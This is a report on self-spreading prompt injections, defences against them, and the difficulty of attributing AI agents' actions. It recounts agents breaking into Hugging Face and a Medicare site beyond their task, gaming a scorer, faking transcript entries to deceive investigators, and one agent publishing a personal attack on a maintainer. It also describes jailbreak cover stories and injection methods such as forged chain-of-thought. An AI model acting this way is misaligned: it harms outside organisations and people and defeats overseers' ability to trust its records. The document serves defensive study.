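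Some habits did pass from one agent to another. On 10 July, an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox and asked others to leave replies there. Some hours later, a different agent looked at another agent's mailbox, wrote that it would adopt the convention, and made its own. Agents also shared a tool for faking parts of their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contain signs of its use or of similar tricks. These ideas spread because they were useful, not because they came with instructions to pass them on.

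Other apparent copies were separate inventions. An agent made a mailbox on 9 July that nobody used, and the investigators believe the one made on 10 July was not based on it. When the main message board opened, a different one had been running for about five hours, but the main board's founder didn't know about it. Agents that run on the same model and face the same problem often come up with the same idea, which can look like contagion in the records.

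The board was more like a worm in how it persisted. Notes remained after the agents that wrote them were gone, as when the founder handed its work to a successor. Erasing the first board did not end the behaviour, because the research model had been trained while that board existed. The model had probably learned to look for other agents, and deleting files could not undo that. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access without needing any contact with those earlier agents.

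Nobody intended the attack the way a worm's author does. The first note was a request for a missing file, and the message that opened the main board was a request for ideas. Spafford's rule, though, is based on propagation, and no text on the board depended on its readers to copy it.

The mind viruses of Papadopoulos and colleagues are a closer match, because agents passed the goal on in their own words and recruited others to it. But a mind virus has to get agents to adopt a new goal, and most of the agents here already wanted to beat the scorer. Nobody has rerun the test without a board, so we don't know how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. Probably far fewer would have succeeded, since the attack relied on tokens and techniques that different agents had found.

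The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had turned off the safety filters that its customers' agents run with, chosen a very persistent model, and let some agents work for days on tasks with no solution. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents running with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get showed less than 1 per cent of the earlier tendency to break into outside systems. This figure is OpenAI's own and comes from agents taking the same test, so it is weaker evidence about agents doing other work for long periods alongside thousands of others.

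### Two other cases without an attacker

On 30 July 2026, while OpenAI was still investigating, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. According to the Anadolu Agency, the breaches dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's equivalent of npm, and the package ran on 15 systems. This case shows that agents can harm outsiders without an attacker, but it is not evidence that goals spread between agents. A package runs wherever a person or program installs it, so one agent acting alone could have reached all 15 systems.

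The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. One run may contain several such actions, so at most 16 per cent of the runs had any. This is better evidence of how often agents take unsanctioned actions than the Hugging Face incident, because Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had already found the board or taken part in the intrusion. But unsanctioned actions include much more than joining an attack.

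Wijk and colleagues, citing the institute's report, say that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards.

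## What stops the spread?

An agent worm spreads only if an agent obeys the payload, writes out a copy of it and gets the copy to another agent. Most worms also need the agent to store the payload, because it otherwise disappears when the session ends. The chances of these steps multiply, so a defence that halves the chance of any one step halves the number of agents that each infected agent infects.

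### Training models to ignore injections

Companies train their models to rank text in their context by its source, with the developer's standing instructions near the top and tool results at the bottom. The models learn this from practice prompt injections, but a model that sees too few kinds learns to ignore only those. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained one model to keep inventing new injections while others learned to resist them.

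1. The software picks a task, such as answering an email, and a place where a stranger could write, such as the body of the email.
2. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the agent post an access key to a website. It writes an injection, tries it on a defending model, reads what the defender did and revises the text.
3. The software puts GPT-Red's final version in place and lets the defender carry on with the task.
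4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection works. The defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the task, so it can't win by refusing everything.
5. Training adjusts both models, and they play again.

With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow kind of attack, so the researchers used many defenders. The whole run took about as much computing as the last stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model.

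OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by reusing the scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human testers attacked AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios and the human testers in 13 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Much of the difference probably comes from being able to test attacks on the defender first. GPT-5.5, the model that GPT-Red started from, did much better than the people when it could test its injections this way, but only about as well as them when it could not.

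One attack that GPT-Red invented imitates a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself before acting. GPT-Red put instructions written like these notes into a search result, and the defending model treated them as its own earlier reasoning. Such attacks worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, but work less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against GPT-Red.

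GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red's message included fake data that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. Better training might have made the agent less likely to trust that data, but ordinary software that checked the sender's account would probably have stopped the attack too.

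### The injections that still work

How well GPT-5.6 resists depends heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human-written injections from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, which a user types in to override the developer's rules | 0.05% |
| New injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
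| Attacks and types of task held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |

The fourth figure, over 90 per cent for the same attacks on GPT-5, comes from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*. Grading errors may account for part of the last range, since Wallace and colleagues say mistakes and ambiguities in some tests prevent any model from getting a perfect score. The tests also leave out the monitors and other safeguards around OpenAI's products, so the rates should be lower in actual use.

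The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8 per cent of "stronger" injections still succeed. An attacker who can keep trying does much better than that. If each attempt has a 3.8 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.962¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Real attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 3.8 per cent could mean that every injection works occasionally, or that a few nearly always work and the rest never do. The second case is better for an attacker who can find out in advance which ones work.

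The 3.8 per cent measures how often an injection made an agent do one forbidden thing, such as leaking a file, not how often it replicated. A worm spreads only if the agent also copies the payload and the next agent obeys the copy. If a complete hop succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time, an infection would grow only when each infected agent reached more than 26 others. That is a lot for agents on a coding team, but not for an agent that can write to everybody in an address book.

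The training also had gaps. MIT Technology Review says that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation or are hidden in images. More importantly for worms, Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not change privileged files such as AGENTS.md. GPT-5.6 has therefore practised rejecting a stranger's request to edit that file, or a similar request, but the training described in the paper gave it no practice with a file that already contains the payload. AgentWorm needs an agent to accept the edit only once, and then uses the infected file at every restart.

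### Wary agents

An agent's owner can't retrain the model but can tell the agent to be careful. In *Mind Viruses*, a one-paragraph warning made agents immune to four payloads. Its main drawback was that it could also apply to legitimate requests.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) examines how defenses against this spread affect cooperation between agents. In its simulations, an attacker took over one agent in a group with a shared goal, and malicious instructions spread from that agent through the group over several hops. The study tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two "vaccines", which were false memories of having safely handled a malicious message. Both approaches reduced the spread, but they tended to make the agents worse at working together.

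Caution can make agents less cooperative because a payload and a colleague's request can look very similar. When Dev's agent asks Elif's agent for a room, a wary agent may want to know who authorised it. Such caution helps only when somebody attacks, but its drawbacks affect every message. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 became more resistant without losing any normal abilities, so training may avoid some of this trade-off. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and it describes them as tests of general capability and needless refusals, which wouldn't necessarily show whether a team of agents cooperates less well.

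### Keeping payloads out of files

The simplest way to keep a payload out of storage is to store less. Cohen and colleagues consider letting an email assistant keep only messages from known senders, or only those the user sent or replied to. The first rule would keep out the attacker's original email, but it does little as the worm spreads further and the payload arrives from people the victim knows. It also leaves the assistant with less correspondence to draw on.

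Zha and Wang, who built the worm that crossed between agent platforms, propose a more elaborate defence called RTW-A. It lets an agent store a stranger's text but restricts what happens when the agent reads that text again. The agent software labels every file as clean or tainted and keeps the label between sessions. Once the model reads anything from an untrusted source, the software treats everything the model writes afterwards as tainted too. The model can't remove the label itself. Removing it requires a fresh context or an outside check, such as one by a person or a fixed program.

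| Kind of text | What the software allows |
|---|---|
| Core instruction files | The agent can't change them; an administrator installs signed updates |
| Ordinary tainted files | The agent can write them, but can't load them into its context while it is still able to send messages or run commands |
| Memory | New notes wait in a separate store; the software admits only entries that fit a fixed form, come from a permitted source and expire |
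| Emails, web pages and messages from other agents | The agent can read and summarise them, but risky actions afterwards need approval or are blocked |

The third rule would let Carla's agent store her dentist's name in memory, but not an instruction to post an update whenever somebody joins a chat. The second rule still lets ordinary programs check or compile a tainted file, as long as they return something limited, such as an error code, and not the file's text.

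Zha and Wang prove that no payload can complete the sequence of being stored, read back and acted on under these rules, provided that the software intercepts every relevant reading and every risky action. The proof doesn't depend on the model recognising an injection, which is an advantage over training. The result is not very surprising, because an agent that can't send anything after reading a stranger's text can't pass that text on.

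The same rule also interferes with legitimate work. Ana's assistant reads a stranger's email every time it answers one, so the software would have to block each reply or ask her about it. If it asks, stopping the attack depends on Ana noticing the payload. Zha and Wang report that the defence stopped all their attacks on one platform and that agents there could still answer requests, update their memory and send messages. They describe these results only in words and do not say how many legitimate actions the software blocked or how much it slowed the agents down, so it is not yet clear whether people would put up with it.

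### Detecting copies

A reply that carries a self-replicating prompt has to contain a long passage from something the model has just read. Cohen and colleagues used this to build a detector for Morris II, which they called the Virtual Donkey. Before the assistant sends a reply, the detector compares it with each email in the model's context and scores the overlap in three ways: exact runs of words, matches that allow for small changes, and the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both. A simple classifier then uses the highest scores to decide whether to flag the reply as a possible worm. If it does, the user gets a warning and can review the reply. The check is fast and takes little compute because no second model has to read the email.

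The researchers trained and tested it on 10,000 replies, half of them infected:

| Test | Worms caught | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, Enron emails | 100% | 1.5% |
| Same prompt with a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| Different jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% |
| Same prompt, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% |

The last row is the most informative because a real detector has to work on the mail of people it was not trained on. To catch every worm in that mailbox, the detector would have had to flag 86 per cent of the clean replies.

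A miss rate of 6.4 per cent may be too high to stop the worm. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues estimate that each infected assistant compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. If users stopped every reply the detector flagged, each would compromise about 1.3, and the worm would still grow. At the 98.8 per cent detection rate from the jailbreak test, the figure would fall to 0.24, and the worm would die out.

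False alarms might be the bigger problem. If one reply in a thousand were infected, then at the rates for Clinton's emails, the detector would raise about 130 false alarms for each worm it caught, and most people would soon stop reading the warnings. *Vigilante* (2008), which describes a system for containing ordinary worms automatically, argues that nobody will widely deploy such systems unless false alarms are negligible.

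Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could have the model translate or encode the copy, or pass on a link to the payload, as AgentWorm did. The detector also checks only what the model writes, so it would miss a payload that the mail program quotes underneath. And it would be of little use in a program like Copilot for Word, where the model is supposed to copy from source documents.

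### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to prevent the model that reads untrusted text from taking actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes one such system, CaMeL, which uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts or drafts what the program needs.

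When Ana asks for replies to the emails that arrived overnight, the first model might write a program that fetches each email, has the second model draft a reply, and sends the reply to the email's sender. The second model reads the stranger's demand for a bank statement, but the program has no step for searching Ana's files, and nothing the second model writes can add one.

CaMeL also has to control what the drafts contain, so it labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before every action. In the Morris II attack, a reply to Ben contained text from the attacker's email and phone numbers from other people's emails. Ben had no right to see either, so CaMeL could block the reply or ask Ana. FIDES, a Microsoft design from the same year, also labels data for trust and secrecy, and enforces rules based on those labels outside the model. RTW-A, from 2026,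 keeps its labels on files so that they still apply in later sessions.

CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without its protections. The loss is modest, but it depends on the task. If Ana tells her agent to work through a to-do list that a customer sent, the first model can't write the program, because the steps are in text it isn't allowed to read. Somebody also has to write the rules about who may see what. And a payload can still make the second model produce a false summary, which Ana may forward to others herself.

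### Limits on sending and human approval

A cruder way to slow a worm is to limit how many new people an agent can write to each day. Suppose an infected agent has 500 contacts, and each has a 2 per cent chance of catching the payload. Without a limit, the agent infects ten others on average. With a limit of 20 recipients a day, it still infects ten, but takes 25 days. If its owner cleans it up after two days, it has reached only 40 contacts and infected 0.8 on average, so the worm dies out. The limit therefore works only if infected agents are also cleaned up quickly. It would barely inconvenience ordinary users, because few need an assistant that writes to hundreds of people in a day, but a company that sends newsletters would need an exception.

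Human approval can stop a worm completely if the person checks each message. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can hide the self-replicating prompt with invisible characters, but a list of stolen phone numbers in a reply to a customer would still be visible. However, people tire of approving messages. Asking only about unusual ones, such as those sent to new recipients or containing text from a different conversation, would leave fewer to check but would miss a worm that travels in normal replies.

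Owners can also remove abilities from an agent. On one of Zha and Wang's platforms, an agent that couldn't write files or send messages didn't keep or spread the infection, but it also couldn't do its job.

### Warning or stopping many agents at once

In an outbreak, someone with control over many agents could do more than the agents' individual owners. A model company could block requests that contain a known payload, or add a warning to the context of every agent that uses its model. The maker of the agent software could release an update that restores the original instruction files. A mail or chat service could delete messages that carry the worm. Acting on many agents at once would also limit reinfection.

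How useful this is depends on how long a worm takes to pass from one agent to the next. A worm that spreads through documents might leave days or weeks to respond, while one that spreads through a busy group chat might leave less than an hour. For worms like the Toronto one, Guan and colleagues advise operators to compare the time the worm needs to spread with the time it takes to test and install a patch. No model company can block the Toronto worm's requests, so operators have to rely on ordinary network security.

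If a company tried to stop the spread by blocking a phrase that also appears in legitimate instructions, agents would fail in thousands of offices at once. A stop also has to reach the right agents, which agent identifiers might make easier, and somebody has to notice the problem first. OpenAI could have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face incident at any time, but its staff missed or misread the signs for weeks.

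### Does every injection have to fail?

One view is that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because people want agents to act on what they read. The evidence so far supports this. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", even after the largest published training run for safety. Designs like CaMeL give firmer guarantees, but they prevent agents from doing some tasks.

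A more hopeful view is that most injections have to fail, but not all of them, because an epidemic ends if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. The two views are compatible because they concern different harms. An attacker who wants Ana's bank statement needs only one injection to succeed, even if 99 fail first, but a worm has to succeed repeatedly, on agents the attacker has never seen and with text he can no longer adjust.

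The hopeful view is more accurate about epidemics, but a worm with a reproduction number below 1 can still do damage if the attacker starts it in many places.

Defences may also fail together. Suppose each infected agent would infect 20 others, as in the estimate for Morris II, and three defences each stop 90 per cent of hops. If the defences fail independently, the number falls to 0.02, but if the payloads that get past one also get past the other two, it falls only to 2 and the number of infected agents keeps growing. Three filters that rely on the same model are likely to fail on the same wording. A trained model, a limit on sending and an owner who cleans up quickly are less likely to fail together, because no wording can get an agent past a limit that the mail service enforces.

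## Why is it hard to tell which agent acted, and for whom?

Stopping an outbreak requires knowing which agents are infected, and holding anyone responsible requires knowing whose agents they are. Both depend on answering the five questions of attribution: which account or machine, which model, which run of the agent, which instruction, and which principal. Investigators in recent cases have gotten stuck on each of these questions.

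### Which account: the break-in at Hugging Face

When Hugging Face found an intruder on its servers in July 2026, it could tell that the intruder was an AI agent but not whose agent it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes many thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company reported the break-in to law enforcement without naming a suspect.

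The agents, which OpenAI was running in a hacking test, used other people's accounts. They had found 14 access tokens of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with each other. They also avoided connecting directly to the servers they had taken over. According to OpenAI's technical report, a script on those servers fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website and uploaded the results to the same place. Other requests went through a public screenshot service, or through a program that an unrelated customer was running at the cloud company Modal.

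Hugging Face's investigation found two better clues: the network name of OpenAI's package store, and an account at an outside storage service where the agents kept files. But a machine's name in an attacker's traffic may only mean that the attacker broke into that machine too, as the agents had done with the package store.

OpenAI had the opposite problem. It had the agents' records but did not know that they concerned Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own hacking test, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

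OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its intruder had taken them. The companies then found that the storage account and the name of the package store also appeared in both investigations. Two attackers can hold the same stolen password, so the credentials alone could have been a coincidence, but it is very unlikely that all three matches were.

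Neither company could have identified the agent from its own records. Identifying it also depended on OpenAI being willing to admit what it had found, which it did publicly the next day. Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that some companies might have been less forthcoming.

### Which model

The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, with safeguards reduced for the test. Hugging Face had guessed instead that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model without any.

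One agent running on OpenAI's internal research model worked out how to make a Hugging Face server run commands, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol later used the same method on another server. The two attacks would have looked much the same to the victim, with little to show which model was behind each. OpenAI could tell them apart only because it had started the agents and knew which model each was running on. Even with access to the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that a small part of the activity came from some other model.

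During its investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to sort through the more than 17,000 events it had logged. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

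The filters could detect attack commands in a request but could not determine whether the sender was an attacker or a victim. OpenAI has since solved this for one customer, Hugging Face, by adding it to a programme that vets security teams in advance and gives them fewer restrictions.

### A break-in that the victim did not notice

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government did not know about the break-in, so it had no reason to look for an attacker. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

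In this case, there is no account to trace. OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without any account or password.

The government learned of this 84 days later. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but did not send its email until 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

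On 15 September, the agency that runs the site confirmed the weakness with the help of its own testers, but a test like that can't show who used it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would look at why government systems had missed the breach. He also said that the agent's activity might have affected three other health websites, but he did not confirm this.

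The harm seems to have been small. The site held aggregated figures, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. But without OpenAI's email, there might have been no known incident to attribute, and an operator with something to hide would not have sent such an email.

### Which run

Once investigators know which company started an agent, they still have to find the particular run, and OpenAI's hacking test had tens of thousands of runs. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the package store, so a login record did not identify the agent. On the message board that agents later built in the store, they chose their own names. The board's founder called itself PHASEONE10841, and another agent with the same task called itself PHASEONE[big].

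Wijk and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the messages, taking 100 at random and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. That is a very good result, but they had the agents' full transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing. Hugging Face could not have done this with its own logs.

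The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each one happened. Most were missing some activity, partly because the agents' containers had restarted. Agents had also faked entries in some transcripts, which showed a different command from the one the computer had run. In one test of this technique, the transcript showed an agent asking the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

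The faked log entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, and setting them up left traces earlier in the transcript. They could not rule out better fakes, because those would be hard to notice. A log is unreliable evidence if the agent it records can alter it, so it is safer to keep the log on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests whether a language model can read a complete and accurate log of a failed task involving several agents and name the agent and the step responsible.

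The test needs a definition of the responsible step. Let F(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the same run with one agent's action at one step replaced by a correct one. The action was a decisive error if

F(τ) = 1 and F(τ′) = 0

so that correcting it would have saved the task. If several actions meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

The researchers collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, had people mark the decisive error in each, and tried three ways of asking a model to find it:

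- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- By halves: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. Some combinations of method and model did worse than random guessing.

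Later work has improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict*, also from 2025, makes the model follow the definition more closely by requiring it to suggest a corrected action and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the right step 47 per cent of the time in systems assembled by software, and 29 per cent of the time in more complex ones built by hand. *AgenTracer*, from the same year, trained a small model specifically for the job that outperformed much larger general ones. Today's models would probably score higher still.

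An investigator with these tools would still be wrong about the step more often than right. That may be good enough for a developer, who can try a fix and see if it helps, but not for accusing somebody. The logs in these tests also recorded ordinary mistakes, but an attacker could design a payload to make the agent act normally for a while first, or to plant a more obvious error for the investigator to find.

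### Which instruction

A log can record every word an agent read and everything it did afterwards without showing which words made it act. When a conventional program acts, an engineer can point to the line of code it followed. A language model calculates each word of its output from everything in its context at once, and it keeps no record of which part, such as a particular email, caused it to act.

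Rerunning the agent with and without the suspicious sentence can at least give a probability. Suppose Ana's agent has deleted a folder. In 100 reruns with a stranger's sentence in the context, the agent deletes the folder 30 times, and in 100 reruns without the sentence it does so five times. The sentence clearly makes deletion more likely. If it never prevents a deletion, then it accounts for

(30 − 5) / 30 ≈ 83%

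of the deletions that happen when it is there. Ana wants to know about one deletion, though, and there remains a one-in-six chance that her agent would have deleted the folder anyway.

The test can also miss a real cause. If two emails carry the same payload, removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there, so the investigator may wrongly clear both. To catch this, she would have to remove passages in combination, and ten suspicious passages give 1,024 combinations to try. Duplicates are likely in a worm outbreak, when several infected contacts write to the same person.

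At Hugging Face, the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could not run this test on the model that mattered most. OpenAI had stopped using its research model and locked away the weights, a sensible precaution after an attack, so the investigators could not prompt it. They had to infer the agents' reasons from what the agents had written at the time.

In those notes, the agents were unusually frank about cheating, and they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning even while they were trying to fake their actions. Such notes are better evidence than an explanation the agent gives afterwards, but they may still leave out something that influenced it. The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for them, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

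The official instructions explain little of what happened. Under them, each agent had to use only one particular flaw in its target or it would fail. On the message board, agents received requests and assignments from other agents that, according to Wijk and colleagues, they "may have taken to be instructions". An investigator with only the original prompts would have found no request to attack another company.

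In other cases the instruction is easy to find. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who installed both coding agents on a server he had broken into and directed them from there. Before cleaning the machine, the server's owner copied the attacker's working directory, which contained the full session logs, including the attacker's prompts. The attacker had typed his instructions directly to the agent, so they clearly came from its user and not from a stranger. Prompts like these show what the attacker wanted, but may not be enough to identify him.

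### Which principal: the agent called MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post under its own name, accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his position. It later posted an apology.

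Shambaugh knew the account, the text and the reason for the quarrel, but not who was running the agent. Anyone can run an OpenClaw agent like this one, and neither GitHub nor the blog required proof of identity. He publicly asked the owner to contact him.

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, called the agent a social experiment, and denied telling it to write the post. The agent had been switching between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything it did. As a result, no one company's records could show whether the operator was telling the truth.

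The operator released the agent's SOUL.md file. It contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down, but no mention of Shambaugh and no instruction to make personal attacks. The operator was unsure how some of the lines had got there. The agent may have added them, since OpenClaw agents can edit their own SOUL.md files.

Shambaugh thought that the agent had most likely written the post without being told to. Its account had been active day and night for more than two days, which suggests that no person was typing. But a short message from the operator could have prompted the post without interrupting that pattern. The same doubt applies to posts on Moltbook, where people could pass as agents. Shambaugh had technical skill, a public record of the agent's activity and a partial confession, but still could not establish who the operator was or what instruction, if any, the agent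 had received.

### From an account to a government: GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic attributed a spying campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it said with "high confidence" was sponsored by the Chinese state. It said the group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

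According to Anthropic, the attackers built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to Claude, which did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at a few points, such as to decide whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Hugging Face had its requests blocked even though it really was defending itself. Claude also made things up, and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

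Anthropic was well placed to answer four of the five questions. The attackers used accounts on its service, so it could see the model, the sessions and the prompts. Anthropic's public report describes the stages of the attack in some detail.

The report gives almost no evidence for the fifth answer. It does not explain what connected the accounts to China or to a government, and China denied involvement. The report also does not name the victims. Security researchers objected that it left out technical traces that such reports normally include, like internet addresses and samples of the attackers' files, which other companies could have compared with their own records.

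There are fair reasons to withhold some of this. Victims may want privacy, and a group that learns how it was identified will avoid the same mistake. Anthropic may also have had information from victims or governments that it could not publish. But outsiders can't tell an attribution backed by strong secret evidence from a weak one. Anthropic also sells Claude for security work, and the report recommended AI for defence, so the company had some commercial interest in the story. The account of how the attackers used Claude deserves a good deal of trust, because it rests on records that Anthropic holds. The claim about the Chinese state may well be true, but outsiders can't check it from what Anthropic published.

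The Hugging Face case shows that an attack's style can mislead people about who was behind it. Hugging Face saw a patient, multi-stage campaign that ran at machine speed over a weekend and hid its commands on public websites. Many people would have suspected a government, but it was a test that had got out of control. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model and says it would be an international crisis. The technical evidence would have looked almost the same. GTG-1002 differs in that people wrote prompts with a false cover story. The prompts show that someone intended the attack, but not which country they worked for.

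### What a worm adds

In all these cases, finding the right agent brought investigators close to the person or company behind it. With a worm, it leads them only to another victim, such as Ana, whose agent was using a valid account. An investigator who answers the first three questions correctly has identified only Ana's mailbox, the model her agent uses and the session in which it followed the payload's instructions.

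To follow the payload back, she needs records and cooperation from the victim at every hop, perhaps at another company in another country. If each victim has kept good enough records 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of following one chain back through ten victims is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

With 90 per cent it is about 35 per cent.

She can improve her chances by starting from many victims, because their chains all lead back to the same few early infections. A gap in one chain then matters less if another chain bypasses it. But every chain passes through the first victim, so if that person's agent deleted the original email, or kept only a rewritten note in its memory, she can't trace any of them further back.

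As a shortcut, a model company could search its customers' records for the earliest copy of the payload. This would work best for a worm that copies its text exactly and mostly infects that company's customers. It would work badly for an idea that agents retell in their own words, or for agents running on their owners' computers. The earliest copy found is also not always the first one released, and Spafford could not determine whether it was for the 1988 worm.

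Even if investigators find the first copy of the worm, it leads them only to the first victim. The sender's address may be false or stolen. An attacker can also start the worm in several places, so that there are several first victims. The attacker doesn't need to contact any of them again, so there may be no later messages to trace.

In the meantime, a mail company that closes every account sending the payload would slow the worm, but also cut off Ana and everyone else whose agent was infected. An attacker could use this against someone they dislike by infecting that person's agent early and letting investigators find it.

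## Would identifiers for agents solve the attribution problem?

Scott Shambaugh had no way to look up who was running the agent that attacked him. An agent identifier could make that possible. It is a checkable label that ties an agent, or one run of it, to a responsible party, much as a number plate ties a car to its owner. Under the main proposals, an investigator could find out which agent acted and under whose authority, but not whether it was following instructions from its owner or from a stranger, which is what she most needs to know in a worm outbreak.

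### An identifier for each run

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is roughly one chat session, or one run of an agent. If Ana's agent read a poisoned email in one session, the identifier would distinguish that session from the agent's other sessions. The identifier would come with facts about the agent, such as past incidents and the identifiers of any agents it started or that started it.

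In one of their examples, a fraudster's agent starts several more agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and tells them to make scam calls. The phone company stores each caller's identifier. When victims complain, the police follow the links between identifiers to the original agent and the user behind it. These links would not help with a worm that spreads from Ana's agent to Ben's by email, because neither agent started the other.

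Anyone can type a false name, so the recipient needs a way to check the identifier, usually a digital signature. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to calculate a signature for a particular text. Anyone can check the signature against the signer's public key, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed. A signature could therefore prove that Ana's AI company issued the identifier. An attacker could still copy the signed identifier and attach it to his own agent, so Chan and colleagues also suggest tying each of an agent's outputs to its identifier.

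A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), adds identity binding and certification. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it, though the name need not be public. Certification lets an outside party vouch for claims about the agent, such as that it can use only certain tools. Certificates are only as reliable as the checks behind them. The paper cites TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them, and research that found its certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Both papers are proposals, and identifiers become useful only when other agents and services recognise them.

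### One delegation, step by step

An identifier shows whose agent it is, but not what the owner has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owner sign a statement of what the agent is allowed to do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let one app read another's data.

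1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token stating who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does this for her in the background. The agent gets its own token with a unique identifier.
3. Ana signs a delegation token. It contains short codes calculated from the other two tokens, which tie it to her and to this agent. It also contains the permission to read invoices, an expiry time and a web address where services can ask whether she has withdrawn it.
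4. The agent presents the tokens to the accounting service.
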